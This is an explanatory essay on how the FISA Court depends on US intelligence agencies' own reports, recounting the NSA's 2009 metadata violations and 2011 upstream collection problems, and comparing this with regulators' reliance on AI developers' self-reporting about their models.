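# What the FISA Court's Record Implies for Overseeing AI Developers

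## What the FISA Court can and cannot see

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, is a federal court in Washington that authorizes and supervises surveillance by US intelligence agencies. Congress created it in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after revelations that agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. The court meets in secret, and most of what its judges know about a surveillance program comes from the agencies that run it. The agencies describe their systems to the court, draft the rules and the definitions in them, and report their own violations. How much an overseer can know under those conditions now matters outside intelligence too, because governments that have begun to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on what AI companies tell them about their own systems.

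### Eleven judges and one party

The Chief Justice of the United States picks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's eleven judges from among sitting federal district judges. They serve part-time, for seven years at most. According to the court's own description, one judge is on duty in Washington each week and handles most of what comes in. A small staff of lawyers, the legal advisors, first reads the government's draft applications, phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out weaknesses. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described much the same routine in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Walton (2013) also mentioned that until 2009 the court had its offices in the headquarters of the Justice Department, whose lawyers argue the government's side.

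Usually only the government appears before the court. A typical hearing includes the judge, a legal advisor, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance. The target does not know about the hearing. The judge may appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert who advises the court. A company that receives an order to hand over data may challenge it, but companies have rarely done so. Yahoo refused to comply in 2007 and lost. A company whose name is still secret objected in 2022 and won a modification of the order.

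The court's opinions are secret too. Congress gets copies of the significant ones, and the public reads what the government declassifies, often months later and redacted. A 2024 law lets a few congressional leaders and their staff attend proceedings. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, doubted that these observers would learn much. In The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency*, he pointed out that informal exchanges over drafts may already have shaped an application before it reaches the judge.

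### Approving rules instead of targets

FISA began with individual applications. In each one, the government names or describes one target, and an officer states under oath the facts that led the government to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone line or account to be monitored. The application must also describe the information the government wants and state how long the surveillance will last, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The judge then decides whether the facts amount to probable cause.

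A judge can assess a case like that reasonably well. The claims concern one target, a legal advisor can ask what supports each one, and scant evidence is easy to notice. In January 2025 the court denied an FBI application involving a classified technique because the government had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places the government wanted to monitor.

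Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers foreigners abroad whose messages American companies carry or store. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification. It names the categories of intelligence the agencies want (terrorism, foreign governments, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking) and sets out the rules they will follow. A judge decides whether the certification satisfies the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The judge does not rule on individual targets, whom agency staff choose.

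Section 702 surveillance has far more targets than surveillance under individual probable-cause orders. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, gives an estimated 606 targets under individual orders in 2025 and 349,823 under Section 702. The court issued 278 individual orders that year and three Section 702 orders, of which two were approvals and one was a refusal.

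Each certification comes with three sets of rules. Targeting procedures set out how the NSA and the FBI establish that someone is a foreigner abroad, and likely to have relevant intelligence, before collecting from that person's phone number or email address. Americans cannot be targets, but their messages to and from targets still end up in the agencies' databases. Minimization procedures therefore limit how agencies keep, use and share information about Americans; an intelligence report will normally refer to "a U.S. person" instead of giving a name. Querying procedures govern searches, called queries, of data the agencies already hold. With narrow exceptions, an analyst may run a query only if it is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence. The agency must keep a record of each query term that concerns an American.

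Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but transition rules keep existing court approvals in effect until they run out. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on the program, dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to revive the section through the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

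Judges can find gaps in written rules by comparing them with the statute. The court's refusal in 2025 concerned the first certification for drug trafficking. The court found that the minimization and querying procedures of the NSA and the CIA did not spell out the stricter test that FISA sets for information about Americans. The government rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the package in April. But judges cannot tell from reading the rules whether a search tool in an FBI office works as assumed in them. For that the court needs reports about practice, above all reports of violations.

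### How a violation reaches a judge

Somebody has to notice a violation before the court can learn of it. POGO, a watchdog group, cites an example from a declassified report by the NSA's inspector general, the agency's internal investigator. An analyst discovered that the general counsel had not approved queries the analyst had run daily for several weeks, and reported it.

The agency's compliance office looks into such a case and passes anything that may be a violation to a joint team from ODNI and the Justice Department's National Security Division. ODNI's *28th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) gives typical examples: collection may have continued while a target was visiting the United States, or an American may have been using a monitored account. The team decides which of these potential incidents are violations, and those go to the court.

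The overseers also look for problems themselves. The Justice Department reviews the NSA's targeting decisions, and since 2024 the law has required its National Security Division to audit every FBI query about an American within 180 days. The division both audits the agencies and represents them before the court, two roles that can conflict.

The judge eventually receives a compliance notice. Rule 13 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) requires the government to notify the judge in writing "immediately" after discovering that it has exceeded what the court approved or broken the law. The notice must describe the violation and its circumstances, any change in how the government will use its authority, and what the government proposes to do with the data it should not have. The government has a parallel duty to report false statements and omissions in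 what it has told the court.

Walton explained that the government has little time to investigate an incident before it must "immediately" report it, so it typically files a preliminary notice with what it knows and a final one after it has established the facts and destroyed any unauthorized data. The court's legal staff read the notices as they arrive and take the significant ones to a judge. Some incidents reach the court in periodic reports instead.

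Rule 13 requires the government to report a violation when it "discovers" one, which may be years after the violation began, but does not require it to look for violations. The rule also does little about conduct that an agency's lawyers believe is permitted. If they read "query" narrowly, they will not consider a search outside that reading a violation, and they will file no notice. Rule 11 also depends on the judgment of government lawyers. It requires the government to explain a new surveillance technique, or a novel issue of technology, when it first asks the court to approve its use, but the lawyers initially decide what is new.

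The number of reported violations depends partly on how much auditors check. Reported violations of Section 702 fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, and ODNI and the Justice Department attributed the fall mainly to their own auditors suspending on-site reviews at some agencies, including at FBI field offices. When the reviews resumed, the auditors found a significant number of improper FBI queries from the pandemic months. A judge who relied only on the number of notices would have wrongly concluded that compliance had improved.

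Compliance rates call for the same caution, because only violations that someone has found can lower them. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) puts the NSA's compliance with its targeting procedures at 99.82 percent or better from 2021 through 2024. It is a staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on civil liberties. The board published it in April 2026 but lacked a quorum and did not vote on it. The compliance figure deserves a fair amount of trust because the Justice Department reviews each NSA targeting decision. An equally high rate would mean much less for an activity that nobody checks in full.

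### What the judges can do, and what they lack

Once a notice arrives, the judge can, under the court's rules, order the government to provide any information the judge considers necessary and can take testimony under oath. Judges sometimes order specific repairs and, less often, tell an agency to stop an activity. They can also shorten the next authorization or attach extra reporting duties to it. If a Section 702 certification falls short, the government must correct it within 30 days, or else stop or not begin the activity in question. According to ODNI, a bad compliance record can also lead the court to limit or end an agency's use of the authority.

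The Attorney General's statistics show that the court approves more than 99 percent of final applications. That rate misleadingly supports critics, including some members of Congress, who call the court a rubber stamp, because the government often rewrites or drops an application after hearing that the judge is unlikely to sign it. When the court began counting in the summer of 2013, it found that 24.4 percent of matters had changed in substance after its questions or actions, though Walton acknowledged that what counts as a substantial change can be a judgment call.

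Later figures look similar. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reports that, of 637 applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2023 and 2024, its judges denied 29 in whole or in part and substantially modified another 135, about a quarter in total. Every Section 702 package since 2015 has also changed in substance during review. So the judges often push back, but they are responding to what the government has submitted.

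The court cannot gather facts for itself. It has no investigators, and its staff cannot log in to an agency's systems to see what a program collects or who has searched the results. In August 2013, when The Washington Post was reporting that the NSA had overstepped its authority thousands of times a year, Walton told the paper in a written statement that the court is "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information that is provided" to it and "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance". ABA Journal's *Surveillance court chief says it must rely on government* contrasted this with President Obama's assurance, two months earlier, that the judges could look over the executive branch's shoulder. The Japan Times (2013) added that the court could not check, short of drastic steps, whether the violations that the government reported as mistakes really were mistakes.

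Walton added that this left the FISA Court "in the same position as any other court" when it enforces its orders. He is partly right, because ordinary judges have no investigators either. But they usually hear from two parties, and the party harmed by a violation has every reason to find it and complain. The subject of a criminal wiretap normally learns about it afterwards, while most people under foreign intelligence surveillance never do. In 2025 the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information. The FISA Court therefore depends on the government for information that other courts get from the government's opponents. It can demand any information, but that power is most useful when a judge already suspects what is missing.

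### The counterpart in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, though laws define the term differently. These companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name the dangerous capabilities they test their models for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and the safeguards required if a model has them. A safety framework plays roughly the same role as targeting and minimization procedures in surveillance, except that no judge has to approve it. The company writes the framework, runs or commissions most of the tests, and normally decides for itself whether a result has crossed one of the thresholds it set.

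Outsiders can check some of this once a model is on sale, because customers and independent researchers can then try it. They cannot do so during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company that it has not released and may never release. Staff may already be using the model to write the company's software or run its experiments. The company holds the records that would show how the model behaves there, such as activity logs, test results and notes on near misses. Outsiders learn about these records mainly from what the company publishes, from testers it has chosen to let in, and from reports that a few recent laws require it to file. The rest comes from leaks and departing employees, at times regulators cannot plan for.

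## Phone and internet records collected or searched outside court orders, 2004 to 2010

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the George W. Bush administration ran a surveillance program called STELLARWIND without seeking orders from the FISA Court. Among other things, the program collected metadata in bulk, meaning records of who phoned or emailed whom and when, but not the contents. From 2004 the Justice Department brought parts of the program under the court's authority. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) explains that this took creative legal interpretation, because Congress had written FISA for surveillance of particular targets.

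The court approved bulk collection of internet metadata in 2004 and of phone records in 2006. The NSA broke the court's rules in both programs from the beginning, but the judges did not learn the extent of the violations until 2009. The violations in the phone program came to light first.

### The 2006 phone order

On 24 May 2006 the court authorized the NSA to collect phone companies' call records in bulk, under a part of FISA that lets the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Nearly all the calls were unrelated to any investigation. Judge Reggie Walton, who later took over the case, noted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that this alone would ordinarily be grounds to reject an application. The court had approved the program anyway, partly because the government swore that analysts needed a complete archive to trace terrorists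 who hide their communications, and partly because there were strict limits on who could search the archive and how.

The main limit was a test called "reasonable articulable suspicion". To search the records with a phone number, the NSA needed specific facts that would lead a sensible person to suspect that the number was linked to one of the terrorist groups named in the order. This standard is lower than probable cause but requires more than a hunch. If the number belonged to an American, the suspicion could not rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or worship, and an NSA lawyer had to check that this rule was met.

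A number that passed could be used as the "seed" for contact chaining. The software listed every number that had been in contact with the seed, then every number in contact with those, for up to three steps. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, three steps would reach about a million numbers. A badly chosen seed could therefore expose many people's calling habits.

### How the alert list worked

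The NSA used the records in a second way, which the 2006 order did not mention. The fullest public account is the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), filed with a sworn declaration by Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director.

Counterterrorism analysts kept an "alert list" of foreign and American phone numbers that interested them. Software compared each day's new call records with the list and sent an alert if a foreign number on the list had been in contact with an American number, or the reverse. If the listed number had already passed the suspicion test, the software could automatically chain through the archive. If it had not, an analyst reviewed it, and no one could use it as a seed unless it passed.

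The NSA applied the test after the comparison, but the court's order required the test before any access to the records.

On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11 percent, had been approved. Walton took these figures from the government's filing, and the NSA's later internal review gives the same split. The NSA was therefore checking Americans' call records every day against 15,900 numbers it had no permission to use.

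The NSA had told the court something quite different. In its first report, in August 2006, it described an alert list of 3,980 numbers and assured the judges that every foreign number on it had passed the test. It repeated much the same description in every later report, up to December 2008. The totals were also wrong. In the December report the NSA gave the size of the alert list as 27,090, far more than the list held a few weeks later. That figure came from the "station table", a separate register of the numbers the NSA had put through the test.

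### "Archived data"

The NSA based its defence on the order's wording, which restricted "access to the archived data". Alexander explained that the NSA normally uses "archived data" to mean data stored in the databases that analysts search, not data still on its way there. Staff had therefore concluded that they could compare incoming records with any number they liked. An NSA lawyer approved procedures on that basis on 25 May 2006, the day after the court issued its order.

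Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity" and that he could see no reason why a judge would make the protection of Americans' records depend on which database they were in. The NSA also decided where to store the records and when to archive them, so on its reading it could decide when the test applied, and compliance became "merely optional". Alexander had added that the lawyer's approval was unsurprising, since the procedures resembled those for the NSA's other collection. Walton replied that if that was true, the NSA's problem was that it had treated records under special court restrictions like records without them, not that it had misunderstood terminology.

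The defence also cannot explain the NSA's reports to the court, though it may explain why the agency ran the alert list as it did. Staff who believed that the test did not apply to the list had no reason to tell the court that every foreign number on it had passed.

Alexander traced the false description to a separate mistake. The managing attorney who drafted the August 2006 report apparently believed that the list worked like a similar one in another NSA program. The attorney circulated the draft and asked colleagues to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The description left out the unapproved part of the list, but the main reviewer on the operational side considered it legally correct because nobody could start chaining from an unapproved number. Alexander also conceded that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of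 how the system fitted together.

### Who noticed

Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division noticed the problem on 9 January 2009, when they asked how the alert process worked during a briefing at the NSA on the phone program. The answer did not match what the court had been told. They emailed the NSA the same day to check, received confirmation on 14 January, and filed a compliance notice on the 15th.

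Justice Department staff had already attended at least eight oversight sessions on the program, and Alexander found no sign that anyone had raised the unapproved numbers at any of them. In April 2006, before the court approved the program, the NSA inspector general's office suggested describing the alert process in the order, but operational staff did not take up the suggestion. When the inspector general studied the program's controls later that year, staff indicated that all the numbers on the alert list had passed the test, so the study focused on searches of the archive.

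The NSA switched off the alert list on 24 January 2009, after it had run for two years and eight months, and only because a repair had failed. Engineers had meant to replace the list with one containing only approved numbers, but mistakenly loaded about 27,000 numbers from the station table. About 600 of these were American numbers that no NSA lawyer had reviewed.

On 17 February the Justice Department argued that the court need not take further action, given the NSA's efforts to fix the problem. The next day NSA staff found that another tool had been searching the phone records with unapproved numbers since May 2006. Analysts used it to see whether a number appeared in the NSA's databases and how many contacts it had. The tool merged the court-restricted records with other data, so analysts who lacked permission to search the phone records did so unknowingly.

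The judges had seen a similar problem before. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts used 2,373 untested foreign numbers to search the records "without being aware they were doing so". The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but more improper searches followed. Their number is unclear because the accounts differ. Walton's order describes two analysts using 280 numbers, while Alexander's declaration describes them making 280 searches. The NSA later counted 14 numbers and three analysts over a slightly longer period.

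### What Walton ordered

In his order of 2 March 2009, Walton wrote that the NSA had violated the limits on access so often that they had "never functioned effectively". The court could not watch the program itself, he wrote, so it had to have every confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply, and it "no longer has such confidence". He was not much impressed by the program's results either. The NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports in almost three years, and the government gave three examples of preliminary investigations that the FBI had opened as a result. Merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant to Walton.

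Walton nevertheless let the NSA go on collecting the records. The government had repeatedly sworn that they were vital to national security, and earlier judges had found the collection lawful so long as the NSA followed the rules. But the government now had to ask the court to approve, case by case, the numbers it wanted to search. If lives were in immediate danger, it could search first but had to notify the court by five o'clock on the next business day. Technicians kept access so that they could maintain the data and build safeguards. The court approved the first batch of numbers on 17 March.

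Alexander had already ordered an "end-to-end" review of every system and process that handled the records. Walton required a full report on the review, an affidavit from the FBI's director on the value of the program, and sworn assurance that any technical fixes had passed tests. He had reason to insist on tests because, in another case before the court, the NSA had discovered that a filter meant to block unauthorized collection had not worked since the day the site opened.

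The reviewers examined 248 components of the system against 93 legal requirements and found nine new areas of concern. One was a database of individual call records that the NSA's own compliance office had not known about and so had never audited. The NSA (2009) concluded in its June report that the violations had no single cause. It blamed a "basic lack of shared understanding" among the people who ran the program, built it, gave legal advice on it and oversaw it. Oversight had also focused more on what analysts did with the records than on what the software did automatically.

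The court later let the NSA approve numbers itself again, but Walton still had complaints. In an order of 5 November 2009, which Donohue cites, he dealt with search results that the NSA had emailed to a list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, he found the agency's reports on such sharing insufficient to settle his concerns.

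### The internet program

Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly first approved the bulk collection of internet metadata in 2004, under the part of FISA that covers pen registers, devices that originally recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone. Congress had extended the law to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" on the internet, but excluded the contents of communications. The two are harder to separate on the internet than in phone calls. A web address, for instance, directs a browser to a page and can also reveal what somebody was looking for.

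Kollar-Kotelly therefore allowed the NSA to collect only certain categories of metadata. The public cannot compare those categories with what the NSA actually collected, because the government blacked out the list, and even the number of categories, before releasing the court's opinions in the years after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Analysts again needed reasonable articulable suspicion before searching, this time about an email address or other internet account.

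Most of what is known about the violations comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion*, in which Judge John Bates recounted the program's history before deciding whether to renew it. The opinion's date is also blacked out, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Bates, J.) (July 2010)* places it in July 2010. Bates cited a Supreme Court ruling from 21 June 2010, which is consistent with that date.

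The government admitted that during the first authorization period the NSA had collected more than the court had approved, because officials who understood Kollar-Kotelly's opinion had not properly explained its requirements to the people carrying them out. She asked specifically whether the NSA had collected any category of data beyond the approved ones. The Deputy Secretary of Defense passed on the NSA director's false assurance that the agency had "at no time" done so, although its inspector general had not finished looking into the question.

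The government also promised that NSA lawyers would inspect samples of the incoming data at least twice every 90 days, and the court made these spot checks mandatory. Vice estimates that the NSA carried out about 25 between 2004 and 2009. None of them led the NSA to tell the court about the excess categories.

In January 2009, soon after learning of the phone violations, Walton ordered the government to check the internet program for similar ones. The government reported one practice as a violation. Analysts had searched American email accounts merely because those accounts had been in contact with an approved account. The government also described a form of automated searching that it considered legal. The emptywheel blog post *Working thread internet dragnet dump 3 early 2009 documents* (2014) accuses the NSA of admitting to one violation when there were several. That is a little unfair,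 since the government disclosed the automated searches. But its lawyers had decided which practices to label as violations, and the NSA later dropped the automated searches too.

More violations came out over the following months. Before the NSA passed information about an American to another agency, a senior official had to determine that it related to counterterrorism and that the recipient needed it to understand the intelligence. NSA analysts had generally sent out reports without this determination. The agency had also put search results into a shared database, where about 47 analysts from the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could read unedited information about Americans. As far as Bates could tell, the NSA had "simply ignored" the rule.

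The NSA then finished an end-to-end review of this program as well, and the government told the court that all the technologies involved "only collect, or collected, authorized metadata". NSA lawyers later discovered that the agency had been collecting unauthorized types of data continuously since 2004. The government said that "virtually every" record the program had generated contained some of this data.

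Almost every record contained at least one piece of information outside the approved categories. A record can hold several pieces, so this does not mean that nearly all the data was unauthorized, and Bates gave no figure for the share that was. He found it extraordinary that the reviewers had missed something they could have seen in practically any record they opened.

### Why Bates renewed it

The program lapsed in the fall of 2009, after Walton expressed doubts about a draft renewal application and the government decided not to file a final version. The draft had not specified all the types of data the government was acquiring. Walton barred the NSA from using the data it had already collected except in response to threats to life.

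When the government returned in 2010, it asked to collect additional categories of data at many more facilities. The NSA expected this to produce 11 to 24 times as many records per day as before. Bates wrote that its track record gave him "pause", but he granted most of the request.

His reasons were partly legal. He accepted that bulk collection was relevant to terrorism investigations, because analysts cannot know in advance which messages will matter and can never recover metadata that nobody captured. The court had already accepted similar reasoning for phone records. He also trusted what the government told him. After three rounds of written answers and long discussions with officials, he believed that it had "now provided an accurate description" of its equipment and the data it gathered. He had asked more questions than his predecessors, but he was no better able to inspect the equipment.

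Bates attached conditions. He refused some of the data types, required training for everyone at the NSA who received search results, and required the agency to report about every 30 days on what it shared with others.

Bates was stricter about the data that the NSA already held. The government wanted to use all of it, including what it had collected without permission. Bates pointed to a section of FISA that makes it a crime to use information from electronic surveillance while knowing, or having reason to know, that the surveillance was unauthorized. He held that the court could not permit a crime, and he refused to rewrite the old orders retroactively to cover what the NSA had done. The agency could use the data it had collected lawfully. It could also use unauthorized data if it had no way of telling that the criminal prohibition applied. Bates allowed this "reluctantly", relying on personal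 assurances from senior officials, and warned them against deliberate ignorance. The program ended in 2011.

### Lies, misunderstandings or bad translation

One could argue from Alexander's own declaration that the NSA deceived the court. He listed the NSA staff who knew, or may have known, before January 2009 that the alert list contained unapproved numbers. Five of them, including two of the agency's lawyers, also received the reports in which the NSA told the court the opposite. The Justice Department also had a motive to call this an innocent mistake, because Walton had raised possible contempt proceedings and criminal contempt requires a willful violation.

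Documents from 2006 weaken the suspicion that the NSA deliberately misled the court. The lawyer who approved the alert procedures added a footnote quoting the court's rule on "archived data", so the NSA did not invent its narrow reading three years later as an excuse. An attorney also asked a group of colleagues to check the draft for errors, which someone trying to mislead the court would be unlikely to do. When the Justice Department's lawyers finally asked how the list worked, NSA staff told them. Alexander pointed out that the five recipients' presence on a distribution list did not prove that they had read the report. Walton did not find that anyone had lied, but he held the government responsible for failing to make sure that its officials understood the system, whatever the cause.

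Miscommunication between engineers and lawyers best explains the problems with the alert list. The engineers knew what the software did and the lawyers knew what the court expected, but each group gave the other's words its own meaning. The government offered the same explanation for the internet program, saying it had failed to turn technical requirements into "accurate and precise technical descriptions for the Court", but the evidence is weaker there. Bates complained that he had received no comprehensive account of how the overcollection happened, and nothing on why it had continued for years under supposedly improved oversight. He wrote that "the most charitable interpretation possible" was that the problems of 2004 had never gone away. Outsiders cannot judge whether that interpretation is correct because the data types are blacked out.

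Neither explanation works for the rule on sharing Americans' information. The rule required a senior official to make a decision before a report went out, with no need for an engineer to interpret it, and for years there is no record that any official did so. The government replied that it had "seemed appropriate at the time" to let other people give the approval, which does not explain why nobody made the required decision. Bates suspected that many staff did not know the rule, and neglect seems the most likely explanation.

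The difference between a lie and an honest error mattered less to the court than one might expect. Walton and Kollar-Kotelly could question witnesses under oath, which gives some protection against lying but little against a witness who sincerely believes a wrong description. At a hearing in August 2006, a judge asked an NSA official to affirm that the first report on the phone program was accurate to the best of the official's knowledge, and the false description stayed in the court's files for another two and a half years. In 2011 Bates complained of a third "substantial misrepresentation" in less than three years, a term that covers honest errors as well as lies.

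## What "upstream" collection took in, 2011

The third misrepresentation concerned Section 702. The NSA gets most of its internet messages under that section from service providers, which hand over a target's messages. It also intercepts traffic on the internet's "backbone", the main links between networks, and calls this upstream collection. In the first half of 2011, upstream collection brought in about 13.26 million items, or 9 percent of the NSA's internet collection under Section 702. FISA Court judges had approved it since 2008, believing that each item was a single message to, from or about a foreign target. But about one item in ten was a bundle of several messages, many of them unrelated to any target.

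### How messages came in bundles

Upstream collection starts with a selector, such as an email address, that the NSA has linked to a target. The NSA's devices search passing traffic for that selector. The selector may appear in a message to or from the target, or in the text of a message between two other people. The NSA called the second kind an "about" communication.

The devices copied "transactions" rather than individual messages. The government defined a transaction as a set of packets (the small units in which data travels) that a device on the internet can understand together. A transaction might contain one email or many. *The NSA Documents, Part II* (Wittes and Bateman, 2013) suggests picturing a snapshot of somebody's inbox. If the selector appeared anywhere in the transaction, the NSA got all of it, because its devices generally could not tell a transaction containing many messages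 from one containing a single message.

Suppose a woman in Ohio checked an email account hosted abroad, and one of the twenty messages that loaded mentioned a target's address. The NSA could have collected all twenty, including one from her sister in Texas.

The NSA was supposed to filter out messages whose sender and recipients were all in the United States, partly by checking IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines online. But internet traffic travels in several legs, and the data for each leg may identify only the machines at its two ends. A message from Ohio to Texas can therefore look foreign if it passes through a foreign server.

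In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's opinion of 3 October 2011, John Bates wrote that earlier judges had understood that the filters would stop such messages except in "theoretically possible" cases. They had also approved only specific categories of "about" communications. Bates later traced the government's inaccurate descriptions to 2006, before Section 702 existed.

The word "communication" probably helped hide the difference. Even in the letter that disclosed the bundles, the government called one a "single Internet communication". An engineer who used the word that way could have read the earlier descriptions without noticing anything wrong, while a judge would have pictured one email. The minimization procedures had the same weakness, because they required analysts to decide whether "a communication" was foreign or domestic, and a bundle could contain both.

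### From a "clarification" to a hearing

On 21 April 2011 the NSA explained the practice to lawyers at the National Security Division and ODNI. The government submitted its yearly Section 702 certifications that same week, one on 20 April and two on 22 April. On 2 May it sent Bates a letter titled "Clarification of National Security Agency's Upstream Collection", which is among the court papers that the Department of Justice (2017) released to a New York Times reporter.

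Bates responded a week later that this was "a matter of serious concern" and ordered written answers by 1 June. He asked how long the NSA had been collecting bundles, how that fitted with what the government had told the court in 2008, and whether the agency could separate the messages. He also asked how the agency could keep collecting bundles without breaking the criminal ban on unauthorized surveillance. Finally, he asked whether there was anything else the court should know.

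The government answered that the NSA had been collecting transactions since before the court first approved a Section 702 certification in 2008. It also said that the agency had never found a wholly domestic message among them. Bates sent more questions in June. On 8 July he told senior Justice Department officials that he still had serious concerns and might be unable to approve the collection.

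The court normally has 30 days to rule on a certification, but it can extend the deadline, and the old authorization stays in force until it rules. Bates granted two extensions at the government's request and then ordered a third on his own initiative. The NSA kept collecting bundles during those five months.

### The sampling study

To address Bates's concerns, the NSA drew a random sample of 50,440 from the roughly 13.25 million upstream transactions that it had collected between 1 January and 30 June 2011 and still held on 14 July. Analysts classified each sampled transaction by hand, and the court had no way to repeat their work.

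The analysts separated 45,359 single messages from 5,081 bundles and examined only the bundles. Ten bundles contained at least one wholly domestic message. Another 4,847 appeared to contain none, and the analysts could not classify the remaining 224 because the data did not show who or where the user was.

Each transaction in the sample represented about 263 in the full collection, so the ten bundles containing a wholly domestic message suggest a total of about 2,600 in six months. Because ten is a small number to extrapolate from, the NSA's statisticians gave a range of 996 to 4,965, at 95 percent confidence. Doubling that range and rounding gives 2,000 to 10,000 such bundles a year.

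The result also undermined the government's assurance that the NSA had never found such a message. Analysts looking for intelligence rarely had reason to check the location of every sender and recipient in a bundle. Bates doubted that they would do better in future, since even a team assigned only to identify domestic messages had found it hard.

### What the NSA had not counted

The NSA had deleted some transactions before drawing the study's sample, and at a hearing on 7 September it could not tell Bates how many. Bates, who called himself "a fairly ignorant mathematician", pointed out that if it had deleted half, every estimate would have to double. Two days later, the U.S. government gave the number in *Govt Letter to FISC with Additional Information re 702* (2011). The NSA had deleted about 18,446 transactions, roughly 0.14 percent of the total, which was too few to change the estimates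 much.

NSA officials argued that their analysts had searched each of the 224 unresolved bundles and found no sign of a purely domestic message. Bates suspected that this group might contain more domestic messages than the rest, because the analysts had already removed the bundles that were clearly foreign. He accepted that the number of such messages was probably small but refused to assume that it was zero.

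Bates worried most about the single messages, which made up 90 percent of the sample. An "about" message between two Americans could pass the filters if it travelled through a foreign server. When an NSA official conceded that this was possible, Bates replied, "It's more than possible, isn't it?" Nobody had checked for such messages.

A team of NSA analysts then worked through all 45,359 messages in 48 hours. Technical data showed that 41,272 of them were not wholly domestic. The analysts read the other 4,087 and found that all but 25 were to or from a target's selector. They judged that at least one person in each of those 25 was abroad, and so found no wholly domestic messages.

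The NSA still gave the court no estimate for single messages across the whole collection. It said only that the chance of finding a domestic one should be smaller than for bundles, and "certainly no greater". Bates turned this statement into a ceiling:

- Ten of the 5,081 bundles contained a domestic message, or 0.197 percent.
- Single messages made up about 90 percent of 13.25 million transactions, or 11,925,000.
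- Applying 0.197 percent to those gives about 23,000 in six months, or 46,000 a year.

*NSA Gathered E-Mails Prior to FISA Court Ordered Revision*, a news summary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes to the NSA an estimate of 56,000 domestic messages a year. That number equals Bates's 46,000 plus 10,000, the upper end of the range for bundles. But Bates, not the NSA, calculated the 46,000, and both numbers in that sum are upper limits.

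The 46,000 figure is also probably much too high. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* items contains no case of something, the true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. The analysts found no domestic messages among the 45,359 they checked, which implies fewer than about 1,600 a year if they classified the messages correctly. A rushed check by the agency under scrutiny is not ideal evidence, but Bates's ceiling assumed a rate that nobody had observed in single messages. He still wrote that the NSA "likely" acquired tens of thousands of domestic ones, and did not explain why he gave the 48-hour check so little weight.

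Another estimate, of Americans' messages with foreigners who were not targets, may be too low. The analysts never counted these messages because they stopped examining a message once they found that one party was abroad. Bates instead inferred them from the "active user" of each bundle, the person whose account was in use, like the woman in Ohio. In 17 bundles the active user was a non-target in the United States, which scales up to about 8,000 bundles a year. In about 1.3 million more a year, the active user was a non-target abroad. Bates reasoned that if only 1 percent of those contained a message involving an American or someone in the United States, that would add over 10,000 bundles. The 1 percent was an illustration, and the true share could be several times higher. In up to 140,000 other bundles a year, the NSA could not identify or locate the active user.

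### Why part of the program was unlawful

Section 702 forbids the government from intentionally acquiring a message if it knows at the time that the sender and all recipients are in the United States. The government argued that it collected domestic messages unintentionally, through a "failure" of its filters. Bates rejected this argument because the devices were working as designed and the NSA now knew they would collect such messages.

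The NSA still won on this point because of the statute's wording about knowledge, which Bates applied to each acquisition separately. The agency knew that it would collect thousands of domestic messages, but its devices could not identify them at the moment of collection. He concluded that the targeting procedures met the statute, though the NSA had "circumvented the spirit" of it. On this reading, an agency whose equipment could identify domestic messages would have broken the law by collecting them. Bates added that the NSA had to keep working on ways to collect only the messages it was seeking.

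The minimization procedures failed because of how the NSA planned to store the bundles. It proposed to leave them unmarked in its general databases for at least five years. An analyst would have to check only the message he or she wanted to use. If the analyst recognized a wholly domestic message, the NSA would delete the whole bundle; otherwise the next analyst would have to start over. Bates thought this tended to "maximize" the retention of Americans' information, when the statute required the NSA to minimize it. He suggested marking the bundles, letting only specially trained analysts handle them, or deleting them sooner. A government representative had acknowledged at the hearing that marking would be better, but nobody had yet studied whether it was feasible.

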